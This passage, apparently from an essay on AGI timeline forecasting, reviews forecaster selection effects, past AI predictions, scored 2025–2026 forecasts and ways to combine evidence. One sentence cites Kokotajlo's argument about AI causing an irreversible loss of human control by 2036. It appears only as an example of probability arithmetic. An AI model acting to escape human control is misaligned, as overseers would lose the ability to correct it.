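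People in AI safety may expect AGI sooner because they have studied the evidence for longer, so selection doesn't show that their early dates are wrong. A survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of study from the effect of who joins the field. But their agreement with each other is weak evidence, because people who disagreed were less likely to join.

Predicting that AGI is close helps the heads of AI companies raise money and hire staff. People who believe it is close are also more likely to start such a company, so their dates would probably be early even if they were all sincere. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says they have the best view of the next generation of models, which outsiders can't see. That is a good reason to take their forecasts for the next year or so seriously, but it is less relevant to dates decades away.

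Superforecasters have neither incentive, but they earned their reputation on questions about the near future. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. The year 2050 is about 29 times as far away as 300 days. AI systems may now forecast as well as superforecasters, and one won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, but they have no record on such distant questions either.

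Superforecasters also had no clear advantage over specialists on related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that in a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. According to 80,000 Hours, Samotsvety's members, unlike the superforecasters, were selected for interest in AI as well as accuracy.

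LEAP should have fewer of these problems because the institute recruited experts from several fields, largely for their professional standing. But about a third of its experts work on AI policy, some of them at organizations that concentrate on advanced AI, such as Epoch AI. Also, only about two thirds of the panel's experts and superforecasters answered both impact surveys, and those who did may be the more interested ones.

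### How much disagreement remains

These are the latest dates from the groups that gave probabilities. The LEAP dates are overall ones, and the Samotsvety dates come from the reader's curve:

| Group | When asked | What AI must do | 25% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Outperform excellent professionals in all non-physical occupations | about 2042 | about 2057 |
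| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Pass a hard Turing test | about 2028 | 2042 |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Automate over 90% of all jobs | 2030 | 2033 |
| Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | Pass four specific tests | March 2028 | November 2030 |

Different definitions explain little of the gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts. The safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs and requires AI to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as people. Both differences should make the safety leaders' date later, yet it is 24 years earlier. Subtracting one to three years from their date to exclude physical work, as one respondent suggested, widens the gap to 25 to 27 years.

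LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation and most of the panel must notice. The AI Impacts survey suggests that requiring AI to master every occupation can add decades to people's answers. But most of the gap remains even on LEAP's impact question, which doesn't require that. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance of an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2040, while more than three quarters of the safety leaders thought AGI more likely than not by 2036 or soon after. Impact should come somewhat later than ability, but a delay of a few years wouldn't explain so large a difference. Most of the difference is probably real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

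None of these groups puts its median date beyond the lives of most people alive today. Even LEAP's overall median of about 2057 is 17 years before 2074, when the average 30-year-old is expected to die. LEAP's figures imply about a 65% chance of AGI by 2074. If the experts kept the same dates conditional on AGI arriving this century, their probability of AGI before 2100 would have to fall from 80% to about 61% before the overall median moved past 2074.

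## How past forecasts have fared

The panels' AGI dates can't be checked yet, but many older forecasts can, and so can many recent ones about smaller steps. People draw opposite lessons from them. Some AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s promised far more than they delivered, which suggests that today's dates are also too early. But progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, and forecasters have mostly expected too little progress since then, which suggests that today's dates are too late.

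### The early hype

Karnofsky (2021) used Muehlhauser's (2016) review of old forecasts to answer the complaint about hype. Muehlhauser had traced famous predictions to their original sources to see what the forecasters meant.

Some of the field's founders were badly wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would cause an "explosive development in science" in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for such a machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

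Other well-known examples are weaker than they look. People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do." In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence. His reading seems a little generous, since Simon did say that machines would be technically able to do the work by 1980, and they were not.

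In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article is unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon alone for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Not all computer scientists shared the founders' optimism. The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Even near the peak of the hype, only 27% said within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The 59% who expected it by 2022 were still too optimistic.

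Muehlhauser judged that one skeptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, was largely correct in his 1965 critique. Dreyfus was criticizing the methods of the 1960s, which relied mainly on explicit rules. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon had suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components share each function. That description fits the neural networks behind today's AI. The early failures are a good reason to distrust confidently predicted dates, but they are weaker evidence about what current methods can achieve.

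### Whether AI is always 20 years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 257 predictions made since 1950. It used the 95 that said when human-level AI would arrive to test two popular jokes about forecasters.

Armstrong and Sotala rejected the idea, often told as a joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from their own deaths. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. There was more support for another joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, which is soon enough to matter but too late to embarrass the forecaster. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future.

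The paper became known for another finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. This was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction. As a result, some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by profession:

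| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, though the number in each group is small. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases toward early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in one version came from the earliest AI scientists, one close circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews.

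A forecaster who always puts AI 20 years away may be reasoning correctly. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing new, should always give a median date about 20 years ahead. Repeating the forecast becomes an error if the forecaster ignores new evidence.

Recent surveys don't fit well with the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Between 2016 and 2024, AI Impacts' respondents cut their expected wait for high-level machine intelligence from 45 years to 18. The latest figure is close to 20 years, but researchers who were just repeating a comfortable number would not have shortened their estimate so much.

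### Dates for particular tasks

AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and AI has now done many of them. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what AI could do by 2023. The table gives six of the tasks, with the last two brought up to date:

| Task | 50% date given in 2016 | 50% date given in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
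| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not yet |

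Some of these cases are easier to judge than others. Three judges agreed that the program Pluribus met the poker standard when it beat professionals, including a World Series champion. Judges also ruled that ChatGPT answered open-ended questions well. Alexander chose the dates for code and the history essay himself, and he called this kind of grading hard and subjective. Computer-checked proofs of famous open problems settle the theorem case. Robots can't yet fold laundry well enough to meet the standard, as Erdil's forecast for next year implies.

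By Alexander's count, the 2016 respondents were too early on six tasks and too late on six, the even split that good median dates should produce. The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI did nine tasks sooner than they expected and none later, and they had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, did five tasks that they had predicted were four to ten years away.

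Survey respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as playing poker. Grace and colleagues explain that AI Impacts kept these tasks so that the two surveys would match. Respondents may have assumed that AI couldn't yet do any task they were asked to forecast, but that assumption can't explain the errors about ChatGPT.

Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, rather than working out a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date for a task moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to their dates, and it would have moved six years if they had repeated the same number of years. So the good results from 2016 may have been partly luck. The 2022 respondents were poor even at guessing the order in which AI would do the tasks, with a correlation of 0.1 to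 0.2 between their order and the real one.

The apparent failures among the 2016 forecasts are also less clear than the successes. Respondents expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and it had not done so by 2023. But the survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried, and perhaps no leading lab had seriously tried.

### Forecasts for 2025

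A better-designed test began on November 30, 2024, when the website AI Digest asked people to forecast a list of measures for the end of 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 respondents by the time the survey closed in January. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results a year later:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
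|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
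| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well overall. Their forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. This is impressive because the best scores rose a lot that year. However, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, and many forecasters answered after seeing its results.

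The survey respondents' biggest mistake was underestimating revenue growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure was out of date, though even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, their forecasts would have given at most $19 billion. The same respondents greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

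Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost nothing to do with their timelines. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was too small to mean anything. This can happen because people may expect similar progress on tests but disagree about how much closer it would bring AI to doing all human work, as Lifland and Erdil did.

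In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project noted that the forecasters had been about right on the tests and had a median date of 2030, which "would naively indicate" that AI was on track for 2030. The group was right to qualify this inference, because forecasters with later dates could make the same claim about their own dates.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025, about five years early.

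This result is less dramatic because the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means solving five. A commenter on the results pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two problems that no earlier model had.

The panel's miss on time horizons is harder to excuse. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The experts' forecast implied a return to the slower growth of 2019 to 2025.

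Todd's October 2026 review found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress even more than AI experts had. He also scored the public, the heads of AI companies and himself. The public did about as badly as the superforecasters, while the company heads were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the rate reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme, projected a revenue rate of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65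 billion. Overall, though, events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can be a sign of a large one later. Shannon described a similar mistake in 1963, writing that people extrapolate in a straight line although technology tends to grow exponentially.

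Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users expected faster progress than occurred. In Todd's review, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

### Famous problems in mathematics

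The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. People had solved only one of them by the start of 2026. These are some forecasts of when AI would solve another:

| Forecasters | When asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
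| LEAP experts | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

The last of the LEAP figures comes from Murphy and colleagues. The LEAP figures also cover AI that substantially helps people solve a problem. The AI Impacts question was about long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems.

OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that two human mathematicians had developed.

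A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He chose the directions at first, but by the end Claude had far surpassed him, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

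The speed of progress surprised even people close to the work. In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a known result on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see even a weaker version of the hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

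An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that the LEAP experts were badly calibrated. A quarter of them had given it at least even odds of happening by 2030. The AI researchers' median was about 28 years too late, which is much harder to excuse. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people answered, and the question required AI to work independently, so Alpöge's collaboration with Claude would not count.

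In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody can forecast. They argued that people can schedule steady work fairly well, but not new insight. Because the problem was so old, they thought a proof was probably not close. They were right that it is hard to predict when insight will come, but it can come much earlier than expected as well as much later. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. The proofs of 2026 greatly weaken that argument for long timelines, at least in fields where a computer can check the idea.

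### Bold predictions that failed

Predictions about whole jobs have been less accurate than predictions about tests. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. Hospitals were still training and hiring them long after 2021. Software became good at finding many kinds of abnormality in scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

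In January 2025 Altman tentatively predicted that the first AI agents would "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. This did not happen at most companies, as the low use of agents shows. At AI companies, where agents now do much of the programming, he was early by about a year.

In the same month, Amodei predicted that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That prediction is close to failing for 2026. AI is now better than almost all humans at proving theorems, but OpenAI's agents still fail at many ordinary research tasks.

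### What short-range errors say about distant dates

When AI passes a test earlier than forecast, it is still hard to tell when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 expected AI to pass a certain test in 2030 and become transformative in 2050, but AI passed the test in 2026. If all progress is five times as fast as the forecaster thought, transformative AI will arrive in 2030. If the test was just easier than it looked, and the remaining 20 years of work are still necessary, it will arrive in 2046. If the test had nothing to do with the remaining obstacles, the date is still 2050.

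The scored forecasts don't settle which of these is right. Epoch AI's review quotes Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. The record on radiologists and office agents supports him. Revenue is evidence against him, because customers pay for usefulness and their spending has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected. But $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of the world economy, so revenue can beat every forecast for several years before AI transforms much.

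The recent misses also have part of their cause in common. Scores in programming and mathematics, time horizons and revenue all grew faster than expected partly because progress sped up after 2024. A forecaster who has already accounted for the faster trend should not move the date again for each miss.

Forecasts over several decades are harder to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old ones to score and learned little, partly because they were often too vague. If nobody has built AGI yet, every AGI forecast whose date has passed was too early. This would be true even if most forecasters had predicted dates that were too late, because those dates can't be proved wrong until AGI arrives. The long list of failed predictions therefore shows that some people were too optimistic, but not that forecasters usually are.

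Mathematics is one of the few areas where AI has reached a milestone decades earlier than forecast. In 2016, researchers predicted that AI would take 50 years to produce a publishable theorem, and it took ten. They also expected robots to match the best humans at laundry within about five years, but after ten years robots still have not. Moving all of their forecasts earlier or later by the same amount would have made one of these two worse.

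## How much weight each kind of evidence should carry

No single correction drawn from the record of past forecasts would fix today's forecasts, so a forecaster has to decide how much to trust each kind of evidence. Davidson's prior does not belong in a weighted average with estimates that already use evidence about AI, because it is the starting point that this evidence is meant to update.

The rail tunnel forecaster, for example, started from 30% and moved to 50% on news of fast digging. Averaging the two figures to get 40% would be a mistake, because the 50% already reflects the comparable tunnels and the average would count them again.

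Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) warned that its results are not all-things-considered probabilities and listed evidence that should change them. The many things AI could not do in 2021 were a reason to lower the chance of AGI in the following few years. Surveys and Cotra's report were reasons to raise the chance for the following decades, and economics could move it either way.

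### Karnofsky's figures as an average and as an update

Suppose Karnofsky had reached his two thirds by 2100 by averaging the survey's 70%, the biological anchors' 80% and Davidson's 20%, with equal weights on the first two. Those two average 75%. If w is the weight on the prior, then:

75% × (1 − w) + 20% × w = 66.7%

This makes w about 15%. For 2060, the survey gives about 50% and the biological anchors slightly more. Their average is already close to Karnofsky's 50%, so the prior's weight would be between zero and about 4%. Giving the prior some weight for 2100 and almost none for 2060 seems hard to justify.

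Karnofsky would reject this reading, since he used the prior only to set the burden of proof. He points out that someone who says a startup will be the next Google has to overcome the fact that almost no startups are. The next step is to ask what makes this one different.

Karnofsky (2021) also explained his 2060 figure in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He wrote that he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would translate that into a 60–65% chance, but he lowered it to 50% because of the burden of proof. So the prior did affect his 2060 figure, though the weighted average suggests he ignored it.

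Karnofsky's figures make more sense as updates to Davidson's prior. The last column gives the likelihood ratio (also called the Bayes factor) that would turn that prior into Karnofsky's figure.

| Date | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's figure | Weight on the prior, if he averaged | Likelihood ratio, if he updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 0–4% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | two thirds | 15% | 8 |

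The two ratios are nearly equal, as one would expect if he had one body of evidence and thought it fairly strong. They slightly overstate how strong he thought it was, because transformative AI is easier to achieve than AGI and so should have a higher prior.

### What the progress since 2021 is worth

The calendar-year version of Davidson's formula gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2100, if nobody has built it by the end of 2026. Different likelihood ratios would change that figure as follows:

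| Likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence is worthless) | 17% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 86% |

Any ratio above about 5 makes AGI by 2100 more likely than not.

One way to choose a ratio is to imagine describing the AI of December 2026 to someone in 2021. It has proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with a mathematician at Anthropic, and it writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Suppose this person sees a 30% chance of such fast progress if AGI will arrive by 2100. A ratio of 3 then means a 10% chance if AGI won't arrive by 2100, a ratio of 10 means 3%, and a ratio of 30 means 1%.

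A ratio of 30 would mean that fast progress before 2026 is 30 times as likely if AGI arrives this century as if it doesn't. That is hard to defend. AGI might fail to arrive because governments ban it or a war stops the research, and fast progress before 2026 is just as likely in those futures as in ones where AGI arrives. If they make up a tenth of the futures without AGI, the ratio can't be higher than 10, however unlikely fast progress is in the rest. AI has also passed impressive milestones before without becoming generally capable, such as beating the world chess champion in 1997.

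But a ratio of 3 seems too low. Chess programs could only play chess, whereas recent progress covers programming, mathematics, hacking and parts of AI research, often with the same model. It has also removed some of the obstacles that skeptics named in advance, such as long tasks and original ideas in mathematics. Without a ban or a disaster, something else would have to keep AI from reaching AGI for another 74 years. A ratio between 5 and 10 is reasonable, which gives a chance of about 50% to 67%. This estimate is for AGI, and the chance of PASTA should be at least as high.

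Multiplying the ratios for separate results is valid only if the results are independent. Time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the proofs in mathematics are not, because all three improved partly as a result of companies training models on tasks with checkable answers. Once you know about one of them, the other two are much less surprising. If each had a ratio of 3, multiplying them would give 27 and wrongly raise the 17% to 85%.

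### Combining rival estimates

Averaging forecasts is appropriate when forecasters have used much the same evidence and still disagree. The two common ways of averaging can give very different answers.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates a chance of less than 1% that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. Samotsvety's forecast from the same year implied about a 50% chance of AI passing a hard Turing test by then. If we ignore the difference in definitions and treat the first estimate as 1%, the two probabilities average 25.5%.

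The other method averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 10, or 9%. If the lower estimate fell to 0.1%, the average probability would still be 25%, but the log-odds method would give 3%.

Averaging log odds makes sense when forecasters have each considered everything they know, because a very low estimate may reflect information the others lack. This method has usually scored slightly better on short-range questions with known answers. Averaging probabilities makes sense when the estimates come from models with incompatible assumptions, only one of which can be right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends it even for two experts who say 1% and 10%, when you don't know which to trust. The main disagreement behind the 2043 estimates is about how to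 model the problem, so the 25% from averaging probabilities is easier to defend than the 9% from averaging log odds.

Epoch AI used both methods in a 2023 review. Eight staff members gave weights to five models and, separately, to five forecasts based on judgment. Epoch AI averaged the probabilities from the models and the log odds of the judgments:

| | Highest weights | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
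|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Biological anchors 50%, Davidson's prior 28% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgments | Samotsvety 40%, Metaculus 23% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

The staff disagreed widely about the weights. One gave the biological anchors 83% and another gave them 14%. Applied to the published figures, their weights give roughly a 69% and a 33% chance of transformative AI by 2100, respectively, so the same five models can support or contradict the claim that it will probably arrive this century. Epoch AI warned that the pooling method can matter even more than the weights. But both pooling methods give about 51% for 2100 when applied directly to the models' published probabilities, so the weights matter much more for that figure.

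Averaging the models also mixes Davidson's prior with a model that uses far more evidence. The only good reason to do this is that the more detailed model might be worthless, so a 28% weight on the prior should mean a 28% chance that the other models are uninformative. Epoch AI described the models as closer to priors and the judgments as closer to conclusions. It therefore makes more sense to treat the second row as an attempt at the final answer than to average the two rows.

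Any set of weights has to change as evidence comes in. Davidson gives the example of a button that makes a popping sound 80% of the time if a hidden coin landed heads, and 1% of the time if it landed tails. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If that press is silent, the chance of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%. Someone who kept the chance of heads at 50% would still expect a pop 40.5% of the time after a hundred silent presses. Cotra's 2020 assumption of slow algorithmic progress should likewise carry much less weight now that measurements have contradicted it.

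### Forecasts that share the same evidence

Five forecasts are worth much less than five independent ones if the forecasters read the same charts and each other's work. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would be as informative as n related ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Here c is the correlation between the forecasters' errors. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 carry about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Adding 95 more with the same correlation would raise that only to about 1.7.

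Nobody has measured how correlated AI timeline forecasts are, but the correlation is probably high. When Epoch posted its review on LessWrong, a commenter complained of a severe echo chamber. Karnofsky and Cotra had influenced each other in conversation, and the Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters already knew about the biological anchors. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared recent forecasts in 2024, raised a similar worry about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view partly because others hold it, and their agreement then looks like new evidence. Most of the median dates the group collected were 10 to 40 years away.

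Counting closely related forecasts as one and widening the combined range is a better remedy than the commenter's, which was to give priors such as Davidson's much more weight. If the forecasters have all made the same mistake, the true date could be earlier or later than they think, and we can't work out which from a prior that ignores AI's abilities.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

A method deserves more weight if it has been accurate before, if it measures something close to transformative AI, and if its answer doesn't change much under different reasonable assumptions.

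One weakness of multiplying the chances of many necessary steps, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, is that the result depends heavily on the estimate for each step. If success requires ten steps, the overall chance is 0.6% when each step has a 60% chance, 11% at 80% each, and 35% at 90% each. Few people can tell a 60% chance from an 80% one for a step that nobody has attempted, but choosing one over the other changes the result by a factor of 18.

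Treating the steps as independent makes this worse. If researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 required achievements, Davidson's version with several independent steps would still estimate the difficulty of the last three as though we had learned nothing from the first 997. He thought this showed that independence is a strong assumption.

The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Kokotajlo argued that several things would all have to be true for AI not to cause an irreversible loss of human control by 2036. For example, models would have to fail to generalize from short tasks to long ones, and researchers would have to find no way to divide up the long tasks. If five such conditions each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be only 17%. The result depends on whether the forecaster lists the conditions for an event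 to happen or for it not to happen.

The biological anchors are more robust when used only to set rough limits. Karnofsky agreed with most criticisms of the method. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI the way it describes, and he expected obstacles other than computing power. But the method suggested that by 2060 companies could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, which would leave decades to solve the other problems. That conclusion holds even if the inputs contain large errors, and the faster growth in effective compute since 2020 has strengthened it.

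Judged in this way, the kinds of evidence are useful for different questions:

| Evidence | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Length of past effort | Only the burden of proof: AGI this century needs good evidence, but not extraordinary evidence. |
| Economic history and growth theory | Only the burden of proof: steady growth in the past doesn't rule out a transformation. |
| Market prices | Very little, except that investors don't seem certain of a transformation within 30 years. |
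| Computing power | The century, by showing roughly when a lack of computing power will stop being a good reason to expect failure. |
| Measured abilities | The next few years, mainly for work with checkable answers. |
| Use in real work | The next few years, by showing what AI still can't do and how slowly firms adopt it. |
| Surveys of researchers | The century, but only roughly, because small changes in wording move the dates by decades. |
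| Forecasting panels | The next few years, where they have a record, and the century with much less confidence. |
| Past forecasts | Only the burden of proof, and how wide a forecaster's range should be. |

For forecasts of the next few years, measured abilities should carry the most weight, adjusted for how much worse AI does in real jobs than in tests. For 2060 and 2100, computing power and the panels' overall judgments should carry most of the weight. Neither is very reliable that far ahead, but both bear more directly on the question than the other evidence does.

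### Trends, reference classes and experts

People who accept all these principles still disagree about how much to trust trends. The writer Scott Alexander relies heavily on trends in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in a sense, and that its remaining weaknesses, such as confusion and poor awareness of its situation, are shrinking about as fast as METR's time horizons are growing.

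Even so, he gives a 25% chance to dates after 2045, partly because he might be wrong about everything and because some smart people expect slow change. He also mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, choosing Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons." His forecast and Lifland's should therefore together count as little more than one forecast.

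In 2021, Karnofsky and Kokotajlo debated how much to trust reference classes. Kokotajlo saw several plausible routes to very powerful AI by 2036. Karnofsky replied that people could have listed several routes in 1970 or 1990 too, and asked what had changed. Kokotajlo pointed to recent advances such as GPT-3 and models approaching the size of the brain. He conceded that he might have found equally exciting advances in any earlier decade, but preferred to argue about the technology itself.

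Karnofsky's question is a good test because answering it requires evidence that would not have been available in the decades when optimists were wrong. He said GPT-3 did not pass because, more than a year after its release, nobody seemed to have made it do anything much like a person doing economically useful work. That is no longer true of AI, so by his reasoning the chance of transformative AI by 2036 should now be well above the 10% he gave as a minimum.

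Anyone who defers to experts still has to choose which experts to trust. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, calls expert opinion a fuzzy data point because it is unclear what qualifies someone to forecast AGI. She suggests looking at how the forecasts have changed, and they have mostly moved earlier. But the latest forecasts should already reflect the news behind those changes, so the trend adds little evidence.

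The choice of experts matters much more for some dates than for others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters gave the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI exists. Convergence Analysis lists the median answers:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI specialists | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The specialists gave AGI nine times the probability that the superforecasters did for 2030, and about twice the probability for 2050. Both groups thought AGI was much more likely than not by 2100, so readers can use the forecasts to judge a newborn's chance of seeing AGI even if they can't decide which group to trust.

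### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide whether short or long timelines are right. He says well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Someone who is confident must think it very unlikely that equally capable people who disagree see things more clearly.

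The experts' own forecasts are also broad. Ord cites one by Kokotajlo for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" summarizes this forecast better than "four years," which most people would take to mean three to five.

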